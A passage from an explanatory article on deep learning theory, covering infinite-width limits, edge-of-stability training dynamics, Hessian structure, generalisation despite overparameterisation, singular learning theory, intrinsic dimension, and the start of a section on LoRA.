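This theory is useful for real networks only if infinite networks resemble them. Simon and colleagues propose that they do in the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large models, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates equations for continuous air. A finer grid takes more computation but reduces the error. By analogy, a wider or deeper network would perform better mainly because it is closer to its infinite limit, and finite size would save data, time, memory and computation but reduce performance somewhat.

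Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. According to Simon and colleagues, one could falsify it by showing that finite size brings a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way. Showing that a finite network does better than its own lazy limit wouldn't be enough, because networks with mean-field scaling can learn features at infinite width too.

The hypothesis also doesn't specify which limit is right. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. If each correction shrinks like 1/depth, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer as depth grows. If it shrinks like 1/√depth, the signal follows a random path. In realistic architectures such as transformers, these two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions. The size of the dataset poses a similar problem. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly,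 so taking only the width to infinity can't reproduce how performance depends on model size. Some theorists therefore let the amount of data and the number of weights grow together at a fixed ratio.

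## How does gradient descent move through a space of billions of dimensions?

Drawings of training usually show a ball rolling down a surface over two weights. Simple calculations show how misleading this picture is about directions, slopes and curvature when there are millions of weights.

### Why pictures mislead

Take two random directions in a space of d dimensions and turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between the two is then the first coordinate of the second direction, written as a list of d coordinates with total length 1. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is therefore typically about

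1/√d

The cosine of the angle between two random directions has a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.001 in a million. With the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 it is 0.0000006, so almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. A random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In a network with a million weights, the slope along a random direction is typically a thousandth of the slope along the gradient, which is why random nudges are a poor way to train.

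A two-dimensional picture of the loss has the same weakness. If we plot the loss over a random plane through the current weights of a network with a million weights, the plane contains on average two millionths of the gradient's squared length. The average curvature along a random direction is the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is 200 and the other 999,999 are zero, that mean is 0.0002, and the plot looks flat even though the one steep direction it misses can determine whether training works.

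### The textbook limit on the learning rate

The standard rule for choosing a learning rate comes from a bowl-shaped loss with a single weight:

L = ½λw²

With learning rate η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. This is the same factor as near a saddle point, except that λ is now positive. For η = 0.01, the result depends on the curvature λ as follows.

| Curvature λ | Multiplier per step | Effect on w |
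|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | shrinks by 1% |
| 100 | 0 | reaches the minimum in one step |
| 150 | −0.5 | changes sign and halves |
| 200 | −1 | jumps between two points forever |
| 210 | −1.1 | changes sign and grows tenfold in about 24 steps |

The steps diverge once λ exceeds 2/η, so a learning rate of 0.01 tolerates curvature up to 200.

A bowl over many weights behaves like a separate one-weight bowl along each eigenvector of its Hessian. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate η for every direction. If the sharpness is just under 200, η can't be much larger than 0.01. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, each step then shrinks the distance to the minimum by only 0.01%. The textbook rule is to keep the learning rate below 2/sharpness throughout training, and ideally near 1/sharpness.

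### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary learning rates break this rule for most of training. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set, so random batches can't explain the result. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

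With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 200. The weights then began jumping back and forth along the top eigenvector, further each time, just as they would in a bowl that is too steep. After about 215 steps, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike. But training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in many architectures, including a small transformer trained on text.

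The initial rise in sharpness is called progressive sharpening. It occurs even in the two-weight network, where the sharpness, or largest eigenvalue, is 0.75 at the starting weights (0.5, 0.5) and 2 at the solution (1, 1). In one standard image classifier, the sharpness would have risen from 6.3 to 2,227.6 with vanishingly small steps. Keeping it below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps, whereas training at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329.

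Another experiment shows that the learning rate limits the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained a network until its sharpness settled at the threshold of 200, then cut the learning rate so that the threshold rose to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wider networks, which fits the lazy regime, where the Hessian hardly changes. It is also weaker in shallow networks and on easy tasks. Its cause is still unclear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives two conditions for sharpening: the sharpness that training would settle at must be higher than the initial sharpness, and the learning rate must be small enough to allow the rise.

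### Why the steps don't diverge

The two-weight network also shows that training can converge even when the learning rate is too large for a nearby minimum to be stable. With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so the minimum at (2, 0.5), whose sharpness is 4.25, is unstable. Suppose training starts close to it, at (2, 0.55), where the output is 1.1 instead of 1. The error changes sign at every step, and its size doubles to about 0.2 within 11 steps. It then shrinks toward zero as the weights settle at about (1.86, 0.54), a minimum whose sharpness of 3.76 is below the threshold.

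A little algebra explains the move. Vanishingly small steps leave w1² − w2² unchanged, but a step of ordinary size multiplies it by

1 − η² × error²

Because the error is squared, overshooting and undershooting both shrink the difference between w1² and w2². The sharpness at a minimum is √((w1² − w2²)² + 4), so it falls as that difference shrinks. The oscillation therefore moves the weights along the valley to a point where the oscillation can no longer grow.

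The final sharpness here is well below the threshold of 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that sharpness often ends further below the threshold in simple, well-understood problems than in neural networks. They constructed another simple function whose sharpness ends just under 2/η, and proved why.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same mechanism works for loss functions in general. Let S be the sharpness, u the top eigenvector, and x the distance that the weights have strayed along u from the middle of the valley. Then

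gradient at the weights ≈ gradient in the middle + x·S·u + ½x² · (gradient of S)

The term x·S·u produces the jumps and changes sign with x, so it cancels over successive steps. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against it, which lowers the sharpness. The textbook analysis omits this last term because it stops at the second derivatives of the loss.

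Now let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues derive the approximate rules

new x = −(1 + ηy) · x

new y = y + η · (α − ½βx²)

where α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β is the squared length of the gradient of S. These rules produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, y rises steadily by ηα per step.
2. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows exponentially.
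3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the last term outweighs the sharpening and y starts to fall.
4. When y drops below zero, x shrinks again and the cycle restarts.

Damian and colleagues compare this to a predator-prey model, in which abundant prey let predators multiply, and the predators then reduce the prey. Their analysis assumes that only one eigenvalue has crossed the threshold. It also assumes progressive sharpening, so it explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η but not why it rises.

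### Following the average path

In practice, several eigenvalues often reach the threshold, and their oscillations affect each other in ways that can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up on predicting each jump and modelled the average path instead. Averaged over several jumps, x is zero but x² isn't. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights move with velocity

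−η · [gradient of L + ½σ² · (gradient of S)]

This is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, plus a penalty on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues find σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value makes the penalty exactly cancel the progressive sharpening, namely

σ² = 2α/β

which is also the value of x² at which Damian and colleagues' cycle balances. The resulting path, called the central flow, moves against the gradient of the loss after removing the part that would raise the sharpness further. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a table of variances and covariances replaces σ², and the flow keeps all of them from rising further.

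They tested this on a transformer for images with η = 0.01. Its largest eigenvalue reached 200 at around step 2,900 and a second one followed at around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted away from them. The theory also predicted the size of the oscillations, and from this the smoothed loss curve:

average loss ≈ loss on the central flow + (total variance of the oscillations) / η

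The real loss is higher than the loss on the central flow because the weights are mostly on the walls of the valley rather than its floor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss on the central flow never rises, so the short rises in the real loss come from the oscillations and don't mean that progress has been lost.

In this theory, a larger learning rate η moves the weights faster but also confines them to regions of lower sharpness, so it can change which solution training reaches. Two-dimensional drawings can't show all of this, because even the simplest case needs separate axes for the oscillation, the sharpness and the remaining progress.

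The derivation is informal and supported mainly by experiments. Its predictions are less accurate at very large learning rates and after big spikes in the loss. Errors are also more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than with squared error. The theory covers only full-batch training.

### Random batches and adaptive optimisers

Almost nobody trains large models on full batches. With random batches, the sharpness generally stays lower and doesn't settle at a predictable value. Larger learning rates and smaller batches reduce it. In 2024, Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed measuring batch sharpness instead, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. In their experiments, mostly on small image classifiers, batch sharpness hovers around 2/η.

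The stability threshold also depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, raises it. With standard momentum set to 0.9, training at a learning rate of 0.01 is stable up to a sharpness of 380 instead of 200. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, also divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its stability depends on the curvature after the same rescaling. Central flows for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, show that its oscillations steer the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. For Adam itself, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the corresponding theory as underdeveloped.

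The best evidence on language models comes from *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs. The models had 43 to 787 million weights and were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. No single eigenvalue gives the stability threshold in this setting, so the researchers estimated it by simulation. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, cancelled any negative curvature, and continued training on this simplified loss at several learning rates. Training is at the edge of stability if the simulation remains stable at a learning rate somewhat below the real one but diverges at a rate slightly above it.

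Many but not all checkpoints passed this test. The edge disappeared when batches were too small, and the batch size at which it appeared depended on the dataset. It also disappeared when the learning rate fell far enough, as it usually does towards the end of pretraining. The edge could return after a moderate cut in the rate, but it didn't return within the run after a large one. Very high learning rates took training well past the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the simulation could tolerate only about a tenth of the rate in use. The real model still trained, but it ended with a higher loss.

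Cai and colleagues also found directions of negative curvature throughout pretraining. Gradient descent on the quadratic approximation diverges along these directions, however small the learning rate, but real training stayed stable. After the first phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one, so the loss was nearly convex by this measure.

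In these results, the edge of stability also appears in real language-model pretraining, but the study's largest model is thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

### A few steep directions

Measurements of the whole Hessian in trained networks repeatedly show a few large eigenvalues and a bulk of others close to zero. In classifiers, the number of large eigenvalues often equals the number of classes. A network with a million weights that sorts images into ten classes would then have about ten steep directions, and the loss would be much flatter along the remaining 999,990.

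Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, explain this number using the scores a classifier computes, one for each class. They found that the direction in weight space that raises a given score fastest, such as the score for "cat", is similar for different images, while the directions for different scores are almost perpendicular. The main part of the Hessian is a combination of these directions, so it has roughly one large eigenvalue per class. Differences between individual images produce the many smaller eigenvalues.

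The relevant classes can be clusters in the inputs rather than the labels. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) studies a version of XOR that has two labels but four clusters of inputs. During training, four eigenvalues separate from the bulk, one for each cluster.

### Does training take place in a tiny subspace?

Guy Gur-Ari and colleagues reported in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly within the span of these few steep directions. This can't be a coincidence, because ten fixed directions out of a million would contain only a hundred-thousandth of a random vector's squared length. Gur-Ari and colleagues treated the bulk as exactly flat, with no gradient in it. If it were, one could train a huge network by following about as many directions as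 there are classes.

Song and colleagues tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024) by removing the part of each gradient that lies in the steep directions. *DOME* (2025) reports that this discarded a large share of the gradient but had little effect on training speed or final accuracy. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes the opposite test, in which the training loss stopped falling when updates kept only the steep part.

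An example with two directions shows how most of the gradient can contribute so little. Suppose the curvature is 199 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, and the learning rate η is 0.01. The weights are 0.01 away from the minimum in the steep direction and 10 away in the flat one.

| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 199 | 0.01 |
| Distance from the minimum | 0.01 | 10 |
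| Gradient | 1.99 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Distance after one step | −0.0099 | 9.999 |

The steep direction accounts for more than 99% of the gradient's squared length but only 2% of the loss. Its large gradient moves the weights from one side of the valley to the other, and the next step moves them back. The gradient in the flat direction is small but points the same way every time, so the steps in that direction add up.

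Large gradients in the steep directions can come from small batches as well as from oscillation at the edge of stability. With small batches, each step uses a slightly different loss, and *DOME* attributes much of the gradient's alignment with the steep directions to this noise. In either case, the size of the gradient in a direction is a poor guide to how much progress training makes there.

The steep directions still matter for stability. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, runs restricted to the bulk from the start often matched or beat ordinary training in accuracy, but many diverged at larger learning rates. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues found in 2019 that sharpness rises more than usual if updates leave out the top eigenvector. This fits the theory of self-stabilisation, in which movement along that direction keeps the sharpness down. *Suspicious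 Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives separate limits on the learning rate for steps in the steep directions and in the bulk, so a rate that works for one may fail for the other.

Most of the gradient's length therefore lies in a few dimensions, at least in classifiers, but the movement that lowers the loss does not. There is better support for a weaker claim, that training can succeed when confined to far fewer dimensions than the network has weights. Fort and Ganguli cite experiments in which it did so within a random subspace. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how the final weights change when the starting weights change, and uses the results to choose subspaces. A small network trained almost as well as usual in well-chosen subspaces of about 300 to 1,000 dimensions, but it needed around 4,000 when the subspace was made of directions in which training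 leaves changes to the starting weights nearly unaltered.

Training within a 300-dimensional subspace is very different from tuning 300 individual weights, because each direction in the subspace generally changes every weight in the network at once, in fixed proportions.

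## Why can a network with more weights than data still predict well?

In classical learning theory, a network is judged by its capacity, which is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. A good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern if the network could have fit only a few of the possible labellings, but not if it could have fit all of them. Ordinary image classifiers turned out to be able to fit any labels, yet they still predict well.

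### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. A photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. The table shows two of the networks. The first, a small version of the Inception classifier, has about 33 weights for each of the 50,000 training images.

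| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on true ones, and the networks could also fit images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any labelling of n examples with d inputs each using 2n + d weights, or 103,072 weights for CIFAR-10.

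A bound that depends only on capacity gives the same guarantee for true and random labels, because the network and the number of images are the same. With random labels, training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by 90 percentage points, so the bound must allow a gap at least that large for the true labels too, which makes it useless. Networks may still generalise, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a useful bound has to take account of more than capacity, such as the data or the particular solution that training finds.

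Regularisers, which are training methods that discourage overfitting, don't explain why the network predicts well either. The runs in the table used neither a penalty on large weights nor randomly cropped copies of the images. Adding both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

The two networks have similar numbers of weights, and both fit the training set perfectly when trained on the true labels, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, so accuracy on new data depends on which setting training reaches.

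### How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to end at certain solutions even though the loss doesn't favour them. The simplest example has two weights and one training example, whose inputs are both 1 and whose desired output is 2. The weights fit the example if

w1 + w2 = 2

If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to each weight is w1 + w2 − 2. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent reaches (1, 1). The settings (2, 0) and (5, −3) fit the example just as well, but (1, 1) has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the settings that fit. Starting from (1, 0), gradient descent reaches (1.5, 0.5), the fitting setting closest to where it started.

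The same holds for any model that is linear in its weights. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* states that if training with very small steps reaches zero loss, it ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. This happens because each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training never moves the weights in a direction that leaves all the model's outputs on the training data unchanged. Networks in the lazy regime follow this rule approximately. For the rich regime, theorists know the implicit bias only in special cases.

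A small norm doesn't guarantee good predictions. For the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) predict 1 and the weights (5, −3) predict 5. Both fit the training example, so we can't tell from it which prediction is right. Which weights have the smallest norm also depends on the units of measurement. Recording the second input in millimetres instead of centimetres changes its value from 1 to 10, and the equation becomes w1 + 10·w2 = 2. Training from zero then ends at about (0.02, 0.2), and the prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.02.

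### Double descent

Often the worst number of weights is the one that only just allows a perfect fit. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 1), and the second of two training examples has an error of 0.09 in its desired output:

w1 + w2 = 2

w1 + 1.01·w2 = 2.1

The only solution is (−8, 10). With as many weights as examples there is no choice, and because the two examples are nearly the same, a small error in the data causes huge errors in the weights. Now add a third weight whose input has no influence on the correct output:

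w1 + w2 + w3 = 2

w1 + 1.01·w2 − w3 = 2.1

The solution with the smallest norm is about (1.02, 1.03, −0.04). It still fits both examples exactly, including the error, but now the weights are almost right.

In linear regression with many random inputs, let γ be the number of weights per training example. When γ is below 1, noise in the training outputs adds, on average, γ/(1 − γ) times its variance to the squared error on new data. *When predict can also explain* applies this formula to the study of neural recordings. When γ is above 1 and all inputs have equal variance, noise adds 1/(γ − 1) times its variance to the error of the solution with the smallest norm, as Trevor Hastie and colleagues showed in 2019.

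| Weights per example | Error from noise, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.1 |

More data can therefore make predictions worse. A model with 1,100 weights has ten times as much error from noise with 1,000 examples as with 550. The solution with the smallest norm also underestimates the correct weights when there are too few examples to determine them, and the formulas leave out this error.

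Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and measured it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Their network had one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so they trained only the output weights. As they added hidden units, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 units and then fell below its earlier minimum. At the peak, the network couldn't classify new digits at all. The norm of the output weights also peaked there and shrank as the network grew further. The best predictions came from the infinitely wide limit, which is a form of kernel regression.

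Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network on 4,000 digits. The peak was near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs for each digit. The number of examples times the number of outputs is thus a better estimate of where the peak falls than the number of examples alone.

*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 in which 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong. With more wrong labels, the peak grew higher and moved towards larger networks, since fitting wrong labels takes more weights. Regularisation can flatten the peak or hide it completely, which Belkin and colleagues suggest is one reason statisticians long overlooked it.

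### When fitting noise does little harm

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data perfectly and still predicting almost as well as possible. Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 100 training examples has one strong input with variance 1 and 10,000 weak inputs with variance 0.0001 each. Only the strong input affects the correct output, but the training outputs also contain noise.

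The solution with the smallest norm gives the strong input a weight only about 1% below the correct value. The weights on the weak inputs easily fit the remaining noise because there are 100 weak inputs for each example. On a new example, the weak inputs take new random values, so their contributions largely cancel and add only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error. The noise also shifts the strong input's weight, which adds another 1%.

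The example fails if the weak inputs are too few or too strong. With only 200 of them, fitting the noise adds about 100% of the noise variance to the error, instead of 1%. With 10,000 inputs that all have variance 1, the solution spreads the real pattern over all of them, and the important weight ends up at about 1% of its correct value.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved general conditions for benign overfitting. The number of directions in which the data vary strongly must be small compared with the number of examples, and so must the total variance. The low-variance directions must far outnumber the examples, and no small group of them may dominate the rest. Benign overfitting in this setting therefore requires more weights than examples.

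Real networks usually fall short of this ideal. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) describes the overfitting of many networks used in practice as tempered, meaning that fitting noise makes the predictions somewhat less accurate but doesn't ruin them. A simple example is a method that copies the label of the most similar training example. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of its predictions will be wrong too, however much data there is. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they randomised some of the labels. The networks always fitted the training set perfectly, but the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

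### Does deep learning need a new theory of generalisation?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of these effects is peculiar to neural networks. He gives the example of a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but if the data lie on a line, it fits the line because the penalty favors lower-degree terms. The experiment with partly random labels gives the same result with Gaussian processes, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression. Researchers described double descent as early as 1989.

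Wilson's general recipe is to allow every function but prefer simple ones, and an older theorem makes this precise. Choose a binary code for networks before looking at the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. If the trained network takes B bits in this code and there are n independent training examples, then with 95% probability

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(B·ln 2 + ln 20) / (2n)]

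With 50,000 examples, the last term is at most 10 percentage points if the network compresses to about 1,400 bits. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Random CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all can't typically be compressed below that. The last term then exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. This bound can therefore differ between true and random labels, unlike a bound based only on capacity.

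Some trained networks can be heavily compressed. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained networks within small random subspaces of the weight space and stored the few resulting coordinates at low precision. According to Wilson, their 2022 bound for a network with millions of weights guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress better than smaller ones after training, and suggests that extra weights enlarge the regions of weight space that contain simple, accurate solutions. Some evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. Its accuracy on new data was competitive with that of networks trained by gradient descent, so the bias towards compressible solutions may come largely from the architecture. But random guessing works only on very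 small problems, and Wilson considers it an open question why the bias is stronger in larger models.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects that this kind of argument leaves the central step unexplained. In the classical theory, low capacity guarantees a small gap whatever the data are like. The newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual solutions, and which solutions count as simple depends on the code, much as the solution with the smallest norm depended on whether lengths were in centimetres or millimetres. The compression bound is valid for any code, but it is useful only if networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. Sterkenburg and colleagues see this as an assumption about the data that needs its own explanation.

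Wilson argues that networks favor patterns that a short program can generate, and that real-world data tend to contain such patterns. This match may not be equally good for all kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not data in tables. Wilson is right that an old theorem can certify a network once someone has trained and compressed it. But the theorem can't be used to predict whether training on a given kind of data will produce a compressible network, and there is still no general explanation for why it does.

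### Language models usually have more data than weights

Large language models usually have more training data than weights, though people often describe them the other way around. LLM-jp-4, for example, was pretrained on about 1,200 tokens for each of its 8.59 billion weights. Choosing among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly is therefore more of a problem when training an image classifier on a small dataset, or fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand examples, than when pretraining a language model.

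*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a language model can store. The researchers trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information and has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As the number of sequences grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences.

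Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower capacity of about 0.78 bits per weight for random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts.

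Even at the lowest of these estimates, image classifiers have plenty of room for random labels, which take only 0.1 bits per weight in the small Inception network. LLM-jp-4, by contrast, can't store most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 3.9 gigabytes, or 0.003 bits per training token. It can still memorise particular passages, especially ones that occur many times.

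Morris and colleagues saw double descent when they trained models on increasing amounts of real text. Predictions on new text got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left to store each example separately has to use patterns shared by many examples.

With this much data, whether the compression bound is useful can depend on how we count examples. At two bytes per weight, LLM-jp-4 takes up 1.4 × 10^11 bits. If all its training tokens were independent examples, the bound would limit the gap in next-token error to about 7 percentage points, even without compression. But tokens in the same document depend on each other. If we count each stretch of 1,000 tokens as one example, the bound exceeds 200 points and guarantees nothing.

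Lotfi and colleagues published the first useful bounds for language models in 2023, treating whole documents as examples. For a compressed model the size of GPT-2 small, with about 124 million weights, they guaranteed a loss of at most about 12.1 bits per token. That is better than the 15.6 bits from guessing uniformly among the 50,257 possible tokens, but far above the four or five bits such models actually reach. In 2024 they treated individual tokens as examples and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. These bounds cover a freshly drawn next token after each stretch of the training text, which is a narrower guarantee than one for new documents.

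### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the number of weights with a measure of how many weight settings are nearly as good as the best one. Let V(ε) be the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and apart from logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model, the loss curves upwards in every direction from a single best setting of the weights, and λ is half the number of weights. The loss w1² + w2² has this shape and two weights, so its λ is 1.

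The loss w1²·w2² has a λ of only 1/2. Up to a factor of two, this is the loss of the network w2·w1·x when the desired output is 0. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. The table shows the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, with both weights between −1 and 1.

| ε | w1² + w2² | w1²·w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
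| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

Each time ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the first share also shrinks by a factor of 100, but the second shrinks by only 6 or 7, or by close to 10 when ε is much smaller.

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every weight setting, raises the probability of settings that fit the data, and averages their predictions. Watanabe proved that when the model can represent the true distribution and the number of training examples n is large, the average excess loss on new data is about λ/n. For a regular model with N weights, this is N/(2n), so 2λ acts as the effective number of weights. A model with two weights and the loss w1²·w2² has one effective weight.

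Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. In 2023, Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate that starts from the trained weights, moves them in a random walk nearby, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise means a lower λ. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to a two-layer transformer with about three million weights and got estimates in the tens. During training, the estimate changed in stages that matched what the model was learning, such as common word pairs and, later, how to repeat earlier passages. The absolute values depend on the settings of the random walk, so comparisons between estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves. In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that for the Pythia family of language models, the estimates closely track how far one can compress a model before its loss rises.

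A common objection is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a single start. When the desired output is 1, every solution of the two-weight network has a local λ of 1/2, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 can settle at (1, 1) and not at (2, 0.5), where the loss curves too sharply. Parity is a more serious case, because a Bayesian learner would find the right subset of 30 bits given enough examples, while gradient descent does no better than guessing.

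One reply is that researchers measure the local λ at weights that gradient descent has reached, so the estimate doesn't assume Bayesian training. But the link from λ to accuracy on new data still depends on the Bayesian theorem. Another reply is that gradient descent and Bayesian learning often agree in practice. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2020 that the functions stochastic gradient descent finds most often are largely those with the highest Bayesian probability. They used small datasets, so their result supports the Bayesian picture more for easy image tasks than for large language models.

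## Why can a trained large model be changed by tuning a few numbers?

Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) can make a language model with 7.6 billion weights noticeably better at maths problems. Nearly everything the model computes still comes from its frozen pretrained weights. As with training in a subspace, each of the 13 numbers changes a large share of the weights at once.

### Intrinsic dimension

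Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced a way to measure how many numbers a training task needs in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They write a network's D weights as

weights = starting weights + P · v

where P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns, and v is a list of d numbers that start at zero. Training adjusts only v, so the weights can move only within a random d-dimensional subspace. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training succeeds, and success usually means reaching 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

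The paper's toy problem has 1,000 weights. The first 100 have to add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten equations have a 990-dimensional set of solutions, and training in random d-dimensional subspaces first succeeded at d = 10. In general, if D is the total number of weights, a random d-dimensional subspace can be expected to meet a flat s-dimensional solution set when d + s is at least D. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line usually crosses a given plane but misses a given line.

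Li and colleagues also trained a network with 199,210 weights from scratch to classify handwritten digits, and tuning about 750 numbers was enough. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning using RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, tuning about 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower for larger models.

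These measurements depend on the training method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the optimiser can fail to find a solution that a subspace contains, and that the result changes with how strictly a successful run is defined. In the same paper, keeping only a network's largest weights and then fine-tuning them often reached a low loss with fewer numbers than training in a random subspace.

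### LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, restricts the changes in another way. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trained correction:

W′ = W + A·B

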